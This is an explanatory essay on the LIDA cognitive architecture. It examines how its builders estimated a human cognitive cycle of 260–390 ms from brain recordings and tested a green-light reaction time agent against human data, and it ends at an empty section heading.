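# Testing the LIDA cognitive architecture against human timing and attention data

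## What LIDA is and what its builders set out to test

LIDA (Learning Intelligent Distribution Agent) is a cognitive architecture, a single model meant to cover everything a mind does between sensing and acting. Most models in psychology cover only one function, such as memory, attention or decision making. Stan Franklin and the Cognitive Computing Research Group at the University of Memphis developed LIDA, drawing mainly on global workspace theory, psychologist Bernard Baars's 1988 account of consciousness. LIDA's forerunner, IDA, was a working program for the US Navy. It exchanged emails with sailors in ordinary English, queried the personnel databases and negotiated each sailor's next posting, a job Navy staff had previously done by phone and email. IDA could not learn, and the L in LIDA stands for the learning the group wanted to add.

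Between 2011 and 2014 the group ran LIDA programs through experiments that psychologists had designed for people. In the simplest one, the program must press a button when a light turns green. It took 283 milliseconds on average, against roughly 200 for an adult human. In *A LIDA Cognitive Model Tutorial*, Franklin, Madl and colleagues describe the task as pressing the button "as soon as it became conscious of the light turning green". The similar reaction times might be evidence that human minds work the way LIDA does. They might also, though this is a much longer step, be a reason to take the word "conscious" seriously when applied to software. Judging either claim requires knowing what the program does between the light turning green and the button press.

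### Global workspace theory

The brain runs an enormous number of specialised processes at the same time, nearly all of them unconscious, while a person is conscious of very little at any moment and of one thing after another. Franklin, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2007), in *LIDA*, outline how Baars's theory connects these facts. Each process is fairly simple and exchanges little information with the rest. For routine tasks, it is enough for some of them to form a coalition. When something new or difficult comes up, a coalition that gains access to the "global workspace" can broadcast its message to all the other processes at once, and any that have something to contribute can join in. According to the theory, the person is conscious of the contents of that broadcast.

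Baars often compares this to a theatre. A spotlight of attention lights one spot on the stage, and the audience in the dark consists of expert networks that receive what the spotlight shows and do most of the processing. The theory involves only this distribution of information, with no little spectator watching the show, though the comparison makes one easy to imagine.

The theory also offers a reason why consciousness is serial when so much of the nervous system is parallel. Each conscious message is broadcast to every process, and two messages broadcast at the same time would tend to overwrite each other, so consciousness has to be narrow.

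Psychologists use "attention" in several senses. LIDA follows Baars, who defines it as the process of bringing content to consciousness. In LIDA, attention selects content, and conscious content is content that has been selected and broadcast.

The LIDA group adds its own hypothesis that all human cognition consists of short, repeated rounds of perceiving, understanding and selecting an action. It calls each round a cognitive cycle and estimates that one lasts roughly 0.25 to 0.4 seconds in humans. Planning, reasoning or making breakfast would then take many cycles, which the group compares to the atoms that make up a molecule.

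### From the green light to the button

*The Timing of the Cognitive Cycle* (Madl, Baars and Franklin, 2011) describes the button-pressing agent module by module, and the tutorial explains how each module is supposed to work in general. Comparing the two shows how much of LIDA the task uses.

The agent's world is a piece of code that holds the colour of the light and the state of the button. A module called Sensory Memory reads this code at regular intervals. The colour arrives as a ready-made value, so nothing resembling vision is involved. Two feature detectors, one for red and one for green, check Sensory Memory for their colour. When the light changes, the green detector passes activation to the "green light" node in Perceptual Associative Memory, a network of nodes and links that stores everything the agent can recognise. Activation is a number that tracks an item's current relevance.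 Once the node's activation exceeds a threshold, a copy goes into the Workspace and the agent has recognised the light, though in the theory's terms this recognition is still preconscious.

In the full model, new items in the Workspace cue long-term memory, which returns associated events and facts. Small programs called structure-building codelets add relations, for instance that one event caused another or that an object belongs to a category. The result is a running model of the agent's current situation. None of this happens in the green-light task. The builders left out episodic memory and structure building because the agent only has to tell green from red.

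Next come the attention codelets. Each one scans the Workspace for a particular kind of content and, on finding it, bundles it into a coalition and moves the coalition to the Global Workspace. The codelet also gives the coalition an activation, which the tutorial makes depend on four things:

- how active the content already is;
- the codelet's own base-level activation, which rises when its coalitions win;
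- how closely the content fits what the codelet is looking for;
- how recently a very strong coalition has won, since a strong win temporarily lowers the activation that any codelet can assign.

The coalition with the highest activation wins, but a program also needs a rule for when to hold the competition. Franklin and colleagues list four triggers: a single coalition's activation exceeds a threshold, the total activation of all waiting coalitions exceeds a second threshold, no new coalition has arrived for some time, and no broadcast has occurred for some time. The last is the default, because a person who is meditating, with nothing urgent going on, remains conscious.

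In the green-light agent, the Global Workspace holds only one coalition at a time, containing either the red node or the green one. The competition for consciousness, which is central to Baars's theory, is therefore reduced to checking whether one number has passed a threshold. Testing the competition requires a task in which several contents are candidates at the same time.

The system then broadcasts the winning content to almost every module. At this point, Madl and colleagues call the agent consciously aware of the light. They are applying a definition, and do not measure or observe anything further in the program.

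In the full model every memory system learns from the broadcast, but Procedural Memory is the one that matters for pressing a button. It stores schemes, each with a context, an action, an expected result and a number for how reliably the action has led to that result. When a scheme's context matches the broadcast, Procedural Memory makes a copy of the scheme and fills in the details of the present situation. The Action Selection module then picks one of these copies. The green-light agent has two schemes, one for pressing the button and one for releasing it or doing nothing. Only one applies at a time, so the selection is trivial. The chosen action passes to Sensory-Motor Memory, and a few lines of code set the button to "pressed".

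The modules in the cycle can work at the same time. Sensory Memory may be taking a new reading while an attention codelet is still working on material from an earlier one, and successive cycles can overlap. Only two steps must be serial. Broadcasts happen one at a time, because the theory allows only one conscious content at a time. Action Selection picks a single behaviour, and it can begin only after a content has been broadcast.

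The second constraint bears on the claim that the agent became conscious of the light before it pressed the button. That order is a rule of the architecture, so the experiment could not have come out otherwise. In theory, LIDA allows some actions that skip the broadcast. One kind is the "alarm", modelled on a driver who brakes before becoming conscious of the car swerving in front. Another is the automatised action, such as taking the next step along an empty pavement. The tutorial lists alarms as not yet implemented and describes automatised action selection as purely conceptual.

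### The model on paper and the model in Java

This gap between the theory and the software appears in all the group's publications, and Franklin, Madl and colleagues carefully distinguish the two in their 2014 overview, *LIDA: A Systems-level Architecture for Cognition, Emotion, and Learning*. Conceptual LIDA is the whole theory, including emotions that motivate action, several kinds of learning, and deliberation in which one idea supports an action and another counts against it. The LIDA framework is Java code that implements part of the theory. A developer specifies an agent's nodes, schemes and parameters in a configuration file, and the framework supplies default versions of most modules. Because sensing and acting depend on the agent's surroundings, the developer has to write much of that code new for each experiment.

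Published descriptions differ on how much of the LIDA theory had been implemented in code. In 2011, Madl and colleagues called the framework "almost completely implemented", but elsewhere in the same paper they called it partially implemented. Three years later, Franklin and colleagues wrote that only a small subset of the conceptual model had been implemented and verified. The "almost completely implemented" and "small subset" descriptions may be closer than they look, since the former refers to the modules of a single cycle and the latter to the whole theory. The tutorial's inventory is consistent with this reading. It lists the Workspace, the Global Workspace, Procedural Memory and Action Selection as fully implemented, perceptual memory, attention codelets and learning as partly implemented, and emotions and volitional decision making as not implemented. The 2014 description is the better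 guide to what an experiment with a LIDA agent can test. A good match with human data supports the parts that were running, but provides very little support for the theory of emotion described in the same article.

The theory and the code also differ in how they treat time. Conceptual LIDA has no central clock, and the cycle is supposed to emerge from many processes that each respond to local conditions. The framework, however, has a scheduler that counts ticks, each standing for one simulated millisecond, and runs every recurring task at a preset interval of ticks. The duration of an agent's cycle therefore depends largely on numbers its builders chose, so it matters a great deal where they got those numbers.

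### What "conscious" means here

The group uses "conscious" in a restricted sense. They call information functionally conscious when it has been broadcast and processes such as action selection can use it, as opposed to information that stays available only locally. Franklin and colleagues take no position on whether animals or artificial agents have phenomenal consciousness, which is felt experience, such as what it is like to see green. Madl (2011), in *Tuning and Verifying a Psychologically Plausible Cognitive Architecture*, a master's thesis at the University of Vienna, likewise writes that LIDA agents "can be said to be functionally conscious", but that the model neither explains nor implements phenomenal consciousness.

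This restraint was less visible in earlier work. In 2007 Franklin and colleagues introduced LIDA as a working model of machine consciousness and hypothesized that the broadcast in humans corresponds to phenomenal consciousness. The 2014 overview still reports global workspace theory's proposal that the winning contents are phenomenally conscious. So the theory ties the broadcast to experience in people, but the builders decline to draw the same conclusion about a program that implements the broadcast. That position is coherent, but it needs a reason for treating people and the program differently, and comparing reaction times does not provide one.

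### One set of numbers for every experiment

The case for building a whole architecture and testing it on several experiments goes back to Allen Newell, one of the founders of artificial intelligence. In 1973 he told psychologists that "You can't play 20 questions with nature and win", meaning that answers about separate laboratory effects would not add up to a theory of the mind. Franklin and colleagues quote the line and offer LIDA as a candidate for the unified theory Newell wanted.

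A weakness of unified models is that they have many adjustable parameters. Besides its timing intervals, LIDA has decay rates for its various memories, a threshold for when something counts as perceived, and a setting that makes action selection more goal-directed or more opportunistic. Someone free to adjust all of these for each experiment could probably match almost any single result fairly well, but the match would reflect the adjustments more than how the mind works.

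Madl and colleagues saw this and set the stricter aim of finding one fixed set of parameter values with which LIDA agents can reproduce many unrelated datasets. Success would be substantial evidence for the model. A failure could also show where the model is wrong. If one experiment came out right only with a low perceptual threshold and another only with a high one, the conflict would reveal a flaw in how the model handles perception. With a stable set, the group could then predict the results of a new experiment by running agents in it, and check those predictions against human subjects.

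LIDA's builders took the starting values from neuroscience. The feature detectors, for example, run every 30 milliseconds because cells in the first visual area of the cortex begin to respond about that long after a stimulus. The builders insist that LIDA models minds and not brains, so it makes no claim about which piece of brain tissue does what, but they hold that its processes must still match the brain's timing. Using brain recordings also has the advantage that the values were not chosen to fit the behaviour that the agents are later compared with, as long as nobody adjusts them afterwards.

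Four agents carry the programme:

- The reaction time agent, which Madl, Baars and Franklin presented in 2011, presses a button when a light turns green.
- The Allport agent, from the same paper, repeats a 1968 experiment by D. A. Allport on when a rapidly jumping line stops appearing to move, a result that Allport took as evidence against the idea that consciousness comes in separate moments.
- The attentional blink agent looks for two targets in a rapid stream of images, a task in which people often miss the second; Madl built it for the 2011 thesis, and Madl and Franklin, in *A LIDA-based Model of the Attentional Blink*, gave a preliminary report on the model in 2012.
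- The attention agent, which Usef Faghihi, Ryan McCall and Franklin described in 2012, responds to a target that appears on the same side of a screen as an earlier cue or on the opposite side.

Madl states that the first three of these agents use the same parameter set. A different team within the group built the attention agent, and the thesis does not cover it. When Franklin and colleagues discussed all four agents in the 2014 overview, they still wrote that the parameters would "ideally" be constant, and described the agents as a first step towards finding them.

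## How the length of a cognitive cycle was estimated from brain recordings

Madl and colleagues put the length of one human cognitive cycle at 260 to 390 milliseconds. They divided the cycle into phases, searched published brain recordings for the timing of each, and arrived at three figures:

- Perception takes 80–100 ms from the moment a stimulus appears.
- The conscious broadcast begins 200–280 ms after the stimulus appears.
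- Action selection takes another 60–110 ms, counted from the start of the broadcast.

The total includes only the last two durations. The time to the broadcast is measured from when the stimulus appears, so the 200–280 ms already includes perceiving the stimulus, making sense of the percept, and getting it into the Global Workspace. The shortest cycle is 200 + 60 = 260 ms and the longest is 280 + 110 = 390 ms. The total would be the same if perception took 50 ms or 150 ms.

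The ends of the range come from the lowest and highest values that Madl and colleagues accepted from about a dozen experiments. The range does not describe differences between people or between one person's trials. Madl and colleagues call the figures working estimates and point out that the experiments used very simple stimuli and mostly required no recall from memory, which can add considerably to the time.

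Madl and colleagues kept to methods that can resolve milliseconds. Electroencephalography (EEG) picks up the brain's electrical activity through the scalp, and magnetoencephalography (MEG) picks up the magnetic fields the same activity produces. Electrodes inside the skull are more precise, but only patients who need brain surgery have them. In transcranial magnetic stimulation, a magnetic pulse briefly disrupts a patch of cortex to show when the brain needs that patch. They left out experiments that relied only on functional MRI, which follows changes in blood oxygen and is far too slow.

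### Perception: 80–100 ms

Liu and colleagues recorded from electrodes in the brains of epilepsy patients. From activity in the occipital lobe, at the back of the head, they could tell what category of object a patient was looking at as early as 100 ms after it appeared. In most of the EEG studies that Madl and colleagues consulted, a wave that appears 90–115 ms after a stimulus likewise carries information about objects.

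Magnetic stimulation is better evidence than decoding, because a pulse that stops someone from seeing must have interrupted something they needed for vision, while a decoded signal may be one the brain doesn't use. Pulses aimed at the visual system impaired vision most when they came 80–100 ms after the stimulus, and later pulses had little or no effect.

Madl and colleagues also cite experiments in which people recognised traits and properties after seeing a stimulus for only 100 ms. These experiments add little evidence about how long perception takes, because the brain goes on processing a picture after it has left the screen. Madl and colleagues also note that responses to sound begin in under 50 ms and that the auditory system has a complete representation by about 100 ms, so they treat 100 ms as a reasonable upper limit for perception in general.

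### The start of the broadcast: 200–280 ms

To time a broadcast in the brain, Madl and colleagues used global workspace theory to define what counts as one. According to the theory, unconscious processing of a picture stays mostly within the visual areas, and conscious processing starts when other areas, such as the prefrontal areas involved in decisions, become highly active. Experiments usually compare brain recordings from trials in which people consciously see a stimulus with recordings from trials in which they do not, to find when the two diverge.

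These are the times that Madl and colleagues collected:

| Experiment | Time (ms) |
|---|---|
| Visible and masked words, electrodes inside the brain | 200–300 |
| Visible and masked stimuli, EEG | 270 |
| Faint grating, present or absent, MEG | 240 |
| Binocular rivalry, EEG | 260–380 |
| Earlier EEG study by the rivalry group, peak synchrony | 220–280 |
| Visual awareness negativity, an EEG difference between seen and unseen stimuli | 200–260 |
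| Attentional blink, gap at which people most often miss the second target | about 225 |

Madl and colleagues then used only the lower limit of each result, reasoning that activity near the upper limits probably includes action selection. Their rule takes the range for the broadcast from the smallest lower limit to the greatest, which gives 200–270 ms for this list. The figure of 280 ms appears only as an upper limit, and they use 200–270 ms in a later calculation. Following the rule would shorten the longest cycle from 390 to 380 ms, which hardly matters for a working estimate.

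A larger problem is that the list mixes the time a stimulus takes to become conscious with intervals between two events. In binocular rivalry, each eye sees a different image and the person's experience switches back and forth between them. The 260–380 ms figure is the time from being conscious of one image to being conscious of the other. The attentional blink figure is the interval between the onsets of two targets. Removing both figures does not change the range, but it leaves less agreement between independent methods than the list suggests.

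The first row comes from Gaillard, Dehaene and colleagues (2009), in *Converging Intracranial Markers of Conscious Access*. They flashed words for 29 ms to ten epilepsy patients with electrodes in their brains. The patients could read the words on some trials. On others, a string of symbols immediately followed the word and made it invisible, and the patients' guesses about whether it was threatening were no better than chance. Brain activity was similar in both kinds of trial for roughly the first 200 ms, then diverged at 215 ms in the occipital lobe, 275 ms in the temporal lobe and 347 ms in the frontal lobe.

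By the criterion that Madl and colleagues adopted, this experiment gives a figure closer to 347 ms than to 200 ms. Gaillard and colleagues think the early occipital difference probably reflects the mask degrading the visual signal before anything becomes conscious, and they tie conscious processing to activity after 300 ms. Their frontal figure is uncertain because all 19 frontal electrodes were in just two patients. Some other differences between visible and invisible words, such as the power of fast brain waves, were already clear between 200 and 300 ms, so the range in the table has some basis, although it does not match the time the experimenters gave for consciousness.

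The 270 ms figure has firmer support. Del Cul, Baillet and Dehaene (2007), in *Brain Dynamics Underlying the Nonlinear Threshold for Access to Consciousness*, showed a digit for 16 ms and started a mask between 16 and 100 ms after the digit's onset. The share of trials on which people reported seeing the digit jumped between delays of 33 and 66 ms rather than rising smoothly. Del Cul and colleagues looked for brain activity that made the same jump, and also compared seen with unseen trials at a single delay, so the stimuli were identical. Visual areas did a good deal of processing before 250 ms whether or not people saw the digit. The activity that correlated with their reports came after 270 ms and covered frontal, parietal and temporal areas.

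The lower bound of 200 ms is therefore based mainly on the visual awareness negativity, which some researchers take as a sign of consciousness and others as a sign of processing that comes before it.

### Action selection: 60–110 ms

Few experiments have timed the choice of an action, and Madl and colleagues derived their figures by subtracting one time from another.

Nachev and colleagues had people plan an eye movement and then sometimes told them to change the plan quickly. When people failed to change it, their eyes moved 107 ms sooner (in the median) than when they succeeded. Madl and colleagues take the 107 ms as the time needed to select a different action, and it is the obvious source of the 110 ms at the top of their range. But a movement that happens to start early is harder to change, so the failures may simply be the trials with early movements, in which case the difference is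 not the duration of any process.

In an EEG experiment by Philiastides and colleagues, people decided whether a degraded picture showed a face. Activity at 300 ms correlated strongly with the decision, and an earlier signal at 220 ms grew with the difficulty of the picture, which the experimenters attributed to attention. The two signals are 80 ms apart. VanRullen and Thorpe asked people to respond to pictures of animals or vehicles. The median response came at about 350 ms, but people could already categorise the pictures better than chance at 250 ms, a difference of about 100 ms. This second figure is probably too long, because it is the gap between the earliest sign of categorisation and a typical response time.

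The lower limit comes from Bauer and colleagues, who recorded MEG while people responded to a stimulus as fast as they could. They found strong fast-wave activity from 200 to 250 ms and a mean reaction time of 279.1 ms. Madl and colleagues subtract 200 ms for the start of the broadcast and 20 ms for the nerve signal to travel from the motor cortex to the hand, which leaves 59.1 ms, or about 60. They say the 20 ms must be subtracted from any result based on a physical response, but they do not subtract it from VanRullen and Thorpe's figure. Doing so would lower that figure to about 80 ms.

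The 60 ms then goes back into the total, where Madl and colleagues add it to the same 200 ms that they had just subtracted:

200 + (279.1 − 200 − 20) = 259.1 ms

The shortest cycle, 260 ms, is the mean reaction time in Bauer's experiment minus 20 ms of nerve conduction. The 200 ms figure from the brain recordings cancels out of the calculation, so the recordings do not affect this limit. A model timed to it should produce reaction times close to those of Bauer's subjects, regardless of when in the cycle the broadcast occurs.

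Taylor and colleagues found that magnetic pulses over an area at the front of the brain that helps prepare movements disrupted people's choice between their left and right hands when delivered 180–300 ms after the stimulus. Madl and colleagues subtract the time of the broadcast, 200–270 ms, and report 20–90 ms for action selection. They then disregard the 20 ms as an outlier, the only value they discard. If they had kept it, the shortest cycle would have been 220 ms.

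The subtraction behind the published estimate of 20 to 90 ms for selection looks wrong. If selection starts with the broadcast, at 200 to 270 ms, and ends when pulses stop having an effect, at 300 ms, it lasts from 300 − 270 = 30 ms to 300 − 200 = 100 ms. The published figures match 200 − 180 and 270 − 180, which is the time between when pulses began to interfere, at 180 ms, and the broadcast. Read that way, the experiment suggests that the brain was already working on the choice before the stimulus became conscious, although a pulse at 180 ms could also have effects that outlast it.

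Madl and colleagues subtract a broadcast time taken from other experiments only in Taylor's case. Their final sum similarly adds selection times from some experiments to broadcast times from others, with different people, stimuli and tasks. The sum also assumes that selection starts only after the broadcast. Madl and colleagues cite evidence that the brain starts preparing several actions in parallel while it is still gathering the information to choose between them, and they take this as support for LIDA's division of work between Procedural Memory and Action Selection. But if the preparation starts before the broadcast, the time from broadcast to response covers only part of that preparation.

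### Theta-gamma coupling

Brain rhythms give a separate bound on the length of the cycle. Large groups of neurons tend to be active in rhythm, and electrodes pick this up as waves. Gamma waves occur 30–150 times per second, and theta waves 4–7 times per second. In theta-gamma coupling, the strength of the gamma activity rises and falls with the theta wave, so bursts of gamma recur at the same point in each theta wave. Different groups of neurons can burst at different points, so a single theta wave can contain several gamma bursts in a row, each from a different group.

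Many studies have linked gamma to the brain's representation of objects: neurons that respond to different features of one object are active in step with each other at gamma frequencies. Theta would then govern how long such an ensemble lasts. In the binocular rivalry experiment, Doesburg and colleagues found gamma networks across the brain that formed and dissolved at theta rates, in time with the switches in what people saw. They proposed that a person can be conscious of only one percept during each period of synchrony, and that the network has to fall out of step before the next can form. Madl and colleagues identify each of these periods with the conscious part of one cognitive cycle. (Whether experience comes in separate moments at all is what the Allport agent is about.)

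The bound follows from the length of a theta wave, which is about 143 ms at seven waves per second and 250 ms at four. If every conscious content needs a theta wave of its own, successive contents must be at least 140–250 ms apart. Madl and colleagues conclude that a cycle takes at least this long, and possibly longer if cycles overlap. Strictly, the argument sets a minimum time between broadcasts. It sets a minimum cycle length only if each cycle starts before the previous one has ended, because a cycle followed by idle time could be shorter than the spacing.

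Support for the bound depends on whether consciousness really goes with this kind of synchrony. Gaillard and colleagues found increased gamma power for visible words, but also a brief increase for invisible ones, so gamma activity alone does not show that someone is conscious of a word. The synchrony they found between distant sites was in the beta range (13–30 waves per second) and came 300–500 ms after the word. They suggest this is because a signal needs 5–15 ms to cross a large distance in the cortex, which is a big part of a gamma wave lasting 10–30 ms but a small part of a beta wave. The slowest waves they analysed were at 8 per second, so their results do not rule out a role for theta, but the results do count against treating long-range gamma synchrony as the established sign of a broadcast.

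### How a 300 ms cycle can happen several times a second

The LIDA group also says that cognitive cycles occur five to ten times a second. This is consistent with the estimate of 260–390 ms per cycle only if cycles overlap, since cycles of that length run one after another would occur only about three or four times a second.

The rate of five to ten cognitive cycles a second predates the estimate from brain recordings. In *The Role of Consciousness in Memory* (2005), Franklin, Baars and colleagues supposed that a cycle takes about 100–200 ms, which gives that rate if cycles don't overlap. They added that cycles do overlap, so the rate could be higher. After 2011 the length given for a cycle roughly doubled but the rate stayed the same, so cycles now have to overlap to reach it.

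It can do so for most of the range. Suppose that a cycle takes 330 ms, with the broadcast at 240 ms and 90 ms for selecting an action, and that a new cycle starts every 150 ms:

| Cycle | Start (ms) | Broadcast (ms) | End (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 240 | 330 |
| 2 | 150 | 390 | 480 |
| 3 | 300 | 540 | 630 |
| 4 | 450 | 690 | 780 |

Each cycle still takes 330 ms, but because cycles overlap, a broadcast occurs every 150 ms, or between six and seven times a second. Similarly, a factory that needs two days to build a car can finish one every hour by working on many at once. This timing is also consistent with LIDA's two serial steps, because no two broadcasts overlap and no two action selections overlap.

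A rate of ten cycles per second is harder to justify. If selecting an action takes 110 ms and the system can select only one at a time, it can complete at most about nine cycles per second. Under the theta argument, the limit is seven. Yet in the tutorial, Franklin and colleagues give a rate of about ten per second and a duration of 200–500 ms. They cite the 2011 study for both, but that study gives a duration of 260–390 ms and a theta rate of four to seven per second.

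Part of the confusion is over the word "cycle". Baars, Franklin and Ramsoy (2013), in *Global workspace dynamics*, describe an "operating cycle of 100–200 ms" in which only one broadcast can occur. This is the time between broadcasts, and the path from stimulus to action can take much longer. They also allow a broadcast to use rhythms somewhat faster than theta, up to 12 waves per second, which would make room for ten broadcasts a second.

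Overlap between cycles makes their rate and duration consistent, but also harder to test. If the spacing between cycles is not specified, almost any rate is compatible with almost any duration. Measuring how long someone takes to respond to a single stimulus constrains the duration but does not reveal the rate. To measure the rate, an experiment has to present stimuli in quick succession.

### Comparison with reaction times and with other architectures

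Madl and colleagues compare their total for the cycle with reaction times from psychology. Young adults respond to a single expected signal in about 190–220 ms. Subtracting 20 ms for nerve conduction leaves 170–200 ms for the cycle. Madl and colleagues call this comparable to their lower limit, although it is 60–90 ms shorter. A cycle this short would end no later than the earliest time they give for the start of the broadcast, leaving no time to select an action afterwards. They attribute the difference to people preparing the response in advance when they expect a signal, which LIDA could not yet do. Choosing between two responses takes people 356–400 ms, which agrees well with the upper end of the range.

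They also set their figures beside three older models. ACT-R, developed mainly by John Anderson, and EPIC, by David Meyer and David Kieras, are architectures in which rules of the form "if this, then do that" select each step. The Model Human Processor of Card, Moran and Newell is an engineering model for predicting how long a person will take over a task. ACT-R and EPIC count the choice of an action as part of cognition and use "action" only for carrying out the movement, so the phases have to be regrouped before they can be compared:

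| Model | Perception (ms) | Stimulus to selected action (ms) | Carrying out the response (ms) | Total (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIDA | 80–100 | 260–390 | about 20 | 280–410 |
| ACT-R | 85 | 185 | 50 | 235 |
| EPIC | 50 | 150 | 50 | 200 |
| Model Human Processor | 100 | 170 | 70 | 240 |

LIDA's timing for perception agrees with that of ACT-R and the Model Human Processor. Its later stages are slower than those of all three models in the comparison, and even its shortest cycle takes 75 ms longer than ACT-R to select an action. However, the Model Human Processor has wide ranges, from 75 to 370 ms for perception and cognition together, and LIDA's figures fall mostly within them.

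The gap may arise because the rival models have no broadcast, so a rule can act on a percept as soon as it is available, whereas LIDA normally has to wait until the percept becomes conscious. If the wait is real, LIDA should do better on tasks that require consciousness and worse on simple reactions. The figures for simple and two-choice reactions loosely fit that pattern, but consciousness need not be the reason, because almost any theory predicts that choosing between two responses takes longer than making one.

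### When conscious access occurs, on current evidence

Researchers still disagree about when a stimulus becomes conscious, and their estimates differ by more than the 80 ms that Madl and colleagues allowed for. Del Cul and colleagues describe two families of theory. In the first, conscious vision depends on the visual areas at the back of the brain. Some supporters date it to the first wave of activity, at about 100 ms, and others to feedback loops within the visual cortex shortly afterwards. In the second, consciousness requires "ignition", a sudden burst of self-sustaining activity across much of the brain, at around 300 ms. This second family includes the brain-based version of global workspace theory developed by Stanislas Dehaene and colleagues.

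The main objection to the late date is that late activity in the front of the brain might come from judging, remembering and reporting a word rather than from seeing it. People can do all three with a word they see, but can only guess at one they don't. Gaillard and colleagues acknowledge this problem. Their patients took somewhat longer over the invisible words, which suggests that they were making an effort there too, but this does not rule out the objection. Asking people just to look does not fully solve the problem either, since they will still read and remember the words they see.

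An experiment by the Cogitate consortium reduced the problem by showing people images they didn't need to respond to. Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*, recorded brain activity in 256 people with functional MRI, MEG or electrodes inside the brain. Supporters of the two theories had agreed in advance on each theory's predictions. Participants watched for particular targets, such as one specific face, while other images appeared for 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds. In each block of trials, two of the four kinds of image were irrelevant to the task. A separate experiment with a surprise memory test confirmed that people consciously saw these images too.

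Workspace theorists predicted a brief ignition in the prefrontal cortex 0.3–0.5 seconds after an image appeared, and another when it disappeared and the person became conscious of the blank screen. In partial support, Ferrante and colleagues found that prefrontal activity distinguished faces from objects whether or not the images mattered to the task, though only for about 0.2–0.4 seconds. Many prefrontal electrodes responded when an image appeared, but none of the 655 showed the predicted responses at both the beginning and the end. They also carried no detectable information about which way a face was turned, although people could plainly see this. Integrated information theory, which places consciousness mainly at the back of the brain, also failed a central test, because the sustained synchrony it predicted there did not appear.

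The results cannot date conscious access, since everyone saw every image and there were no unseen trials for comparison. They do bear on the idea of repeated broadcasts. Workspace theorists expected the brain to hold an unchanging image silently between its appearance and its disappearance. LIDA is supposed to broadcast several times a second, so a picture that someone watches for 1.5 seconds should be broadcast repeatedly. The prefrontal recordings contain no obvious trace of that. The LIDA group could reply that its model makes no claims about brain regions, or that later broadcasts are not locked to the start of the image and so disappear when researchers average over trials. Either reply is reasonable, but the first would weaken the case for using prefrontal activity to time the broadcast.

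The consortium declined to declare a winner. *Beyond Cortical Signatures*, a later paper, notes that supporters of the workspace theory have published their own interpretation of the data, and argues that the more important lesson concerns the measurements. *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Gibbons, McBride and colleagues, 2026) describes plans to test both theories in monkeys and mice.

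Dehaene continues to defend the late date. His March 2026 lecture at the Collège de France in Paris, *La temporalité du traitement conscient*, assigns the first 100 ms after a stimulus to a wave of activity running forward through the brain, the next 100 ms to local loops, 200–300 ms to amplification from higher areas, and 300–600 ms to sustained activity. In an attentional blink experiment by Sergent and colleagues, brain activity looked the same at 96 and 180 ms whether people saw or missed the second target, then diverged suddenly at around 270 ms. This is stronger evidence than masking provides, because the second target is the same on both kinds of trial and people miss it only because they are busy with the first.

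A later experiment by Marti and Dehaene suggests why early and late markers can both look convincing. People watched 12 images at a rate of nine a second and had to report the one in a green frame. A computer program could identify every image from the brain recordings, including those people were not trying to report. The target gained an advantage in two steps. The first, at about 170 ms, was gradual and favoured several candidates. The second, at about 370 ms, was all-or-none and matched what people reported seeing. An early signal can therefore predict awareness because it helps determine which image will become conscious, even if that happens later.

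Dehaene also argues that conscious access has no fixed time. When people have to respond to two stimuli in quick succession, early processing of the second is not delayed, but the late stage waits until the first task is finished. People do not notice this delay and believe that the second stimulus arrived later than it did. Sergent and colleagues flashed a faint pattern and drew attention to its location only after it had disappeared, which made people see patterns they would otherwise have missed. The 200–280 ms estimate by Madl and colleagues can therefore apply only to someone attending to a single clear stimulus, which is roughly how they present it. The delay in the two-stimulus task is also hard to reconcile with a new broadcast every 100 or 150 ms, unless processing the first stimulus takes several cycles.

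Bauer's subjects responded after 279 ms on average, so the command must have left the motor cortex at about 259 ms. If a stimulus becomes conscious at 300 ms, the late date, they had typically chosen to respond about 40 ms before they were conscious of the light. A plain, expected light may well reach consciousness sooner than a masked digit or the second target in a rapid stream, but none of these experiments measured that. On the late date, fast reactions begin before the broadcast, and people would be pressing the button by something like LIDA's automatised actions or alarms, neither of which the green-light agent has.

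## The reaction time agent

Madl and colleagues first used their estimate of the cognitive cycle in the green-light agent, which has to press a button as quickly as possible when a red light turns green. They built the agent mainly to find timing settings that would make a LIDA cycle run at roughly human speed, so that later agents could use the same settings.

The task leaves most of LIDA idle. There are only two colours to detect, one coalition at a time and one applicable action, so the program spends nearly all the time between the light and the button press waiting for its next scheduled step.

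### The five timing settings

Madl and colleagues list five of the scheduler's settings as the most important, in ticks of one simulated millisecond:

| Setting | Ticks | What it controls | Where the value came from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensory Memory | 20 | How often the agent reads its environment | Specific to this task; each new agent needs its own value |
| Feature detectors | 30 | How often the detectors check for their colour | Cells in the first visual area begin to respond about 30 ms after a stimulus |
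| Attention codelets | 200 | How often the codelets search the Workspace | Earliest estimated start of the broadcast |
| No-broadcast trigger | 200 | How long after one broadcast the system sends another by default | Earliest estimated start of the broadcast |
| Procedural Memory | 110 | How often the agent retrieves the applicable actions and selects one | Longest estimate for action selection |

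The 30 ms setting has the most evidence behind it. Besides the response delay of visual cells, Madl and colleagues cite experiments in which people could classify pictures shown for only 20 or 30 ms. They also note that these cells fire at most about 45 times a second, or once every 22 ms. But a response delay, an exposure time and a firing rate are not intervals between checks. For example, a 30 ms response delay makes every signal 30 ms late, whereas a detector that checks every 30 ms adds a delay of anything from 0 to 30 ms.

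The attention setting has a similar problem. Madl and colleagues estimated that the time from stimulus to broadcast, including perception, is 200 ms. The agent uses that figure as the interval for a single step that comes after perception.

Madl and colleagues set Procedural Memory to the longest human estimate, 110 ms, because they did not yet know how long LIDA's action selection would take internally. The long setting kept the task from restarting before it had finished. In this agent, selection takes almost no time, and the 110 ms is the gap between one opportunity to act and the next.

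The settings also do not match the human timings phase by phase. Human perception is estimated to take 80–100 ms, but the agent's reading of the environment and detection of the colour delay the signal by at most 50 ms, unless the green node needs several passes to reach its threshold. Madl concedes that the agent's low-level perception and action are not neurally realistic, because its environment is so simple, and claims only that the agent is psychologically plausible.

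### The result

The agent took 283 ms on average over 30 trials. Madl and colleagues compare this with 200 ms for adult humans, a figure that Madl's thesis attributes to Kosinski and Cummings. They call the two comparable, with a difference of about 40%. They plot the agent's 30 reaction times but compare only the average with human data, and they did not test any human subjects themselves.

The size of the gap between the agent and people depends on whether the human times include the delay for a nerve signal to reach the hand. The agent has no such delay, so the fairer comparison is with the 170–200 ms that people take without it, which makes the agent roughly 40–65% slower. However, the people in Bauer's experiment, which supplied the shortest estimate for action selection, averaged 279 ms in a simple reaction task, almost the same as the agent. Human averages from different experiments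 can evidently differ by about as much as this gap.

### How the settings produce the reaction time
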